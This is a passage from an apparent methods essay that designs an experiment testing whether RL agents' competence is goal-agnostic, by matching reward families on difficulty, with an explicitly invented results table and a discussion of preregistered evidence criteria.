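2. Before training PPO, count the steps GORP needs to reach a score of 0.8 on each reward, where random play scores 0 and the best possible return scores 1. Keep the rewards that take between 50,000 and 100,000 steps.
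3. Tune PPO equally for every reward, with 20 trial runs over the same list of settings. Then do ten new runs with the best settings. If a run never reaches 0.8, count it as slower than all those that do.
4. Train ten agents on the curiosity bonus alone and score them on every reward. This no-reward baseline shows how much of a score comes from the training method.
5. Train PPO on several pairs of mirror-image rewards to see how much results differ by chance.
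6. Repeat the experiment with DQN, because a match, like a well-designed reward, may suit only one learner.

The researchers also have to say in advance what would count as evidence. They could calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of two families' median learning times. If the whole interval lies between 0.67 and 1.5, the result counts as evidence for goal-agnostic competence. If the whole interval lies outside that range, the result counts against it. Anything else is inconclusive. They could set a similar margin of 0.05 for final scores.

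The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Family | Rewards kept | Median steps to 0.8 | Final score | Score from curiosity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a region | 34 | 150,000 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Slow waves | 41 | 140,000 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Patternless | 22 | 420,000 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Avoid a region | 2 | too few to compare | too few to compare | too few to compare |

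Slow-wave rewards take 0.93 times as long to learn as region rewards. If the interval around that ratio runs from 0.80 to 1.10, the result is evidence that competence is goal-agnostic. Patternless rewards take 2.8 times as long as region rewards, which is evidence against goal-agnostic competence if the interval runs from 2.1 to 3.7. Chance is unlikely to explain this larger difference if mirror-image pairs never differ by more than a factor of 1.2.

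We can account for the baseline by measuring how much of the gap between it and a perfect score the agent closed. For regions, this is (0.96 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 95%. It is also 95% for slow waves, but only 85% for patternless rewards.

Nearly all the "avoid a region" rewards dropped out because they were too easy for GORP, so the matched comparison doesn't cover them. The 22 patternless rewards that remain may also be atypical of patternless rewards in general. The researchers should also report the results for all 400 rewards. These unmatched results show how much the choice of reward matters in practice, while the matched results show whether it still matters when GORP takes equally long to learn each reward.

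A defender of goal-agnostic competence might object that a reward's lack of pattern makes it harder to learn, so a proper measure of difficulty should include it. This objection is reasonable if it is made before the experiment. The researchers could then match rewards on smoothness too, though the claim would no longer cover comparisons between smooth and patternless rewards. But if the defender can add the cause of any gap to the definition of difficulty after seeing the results, no experiment could count against the claim.
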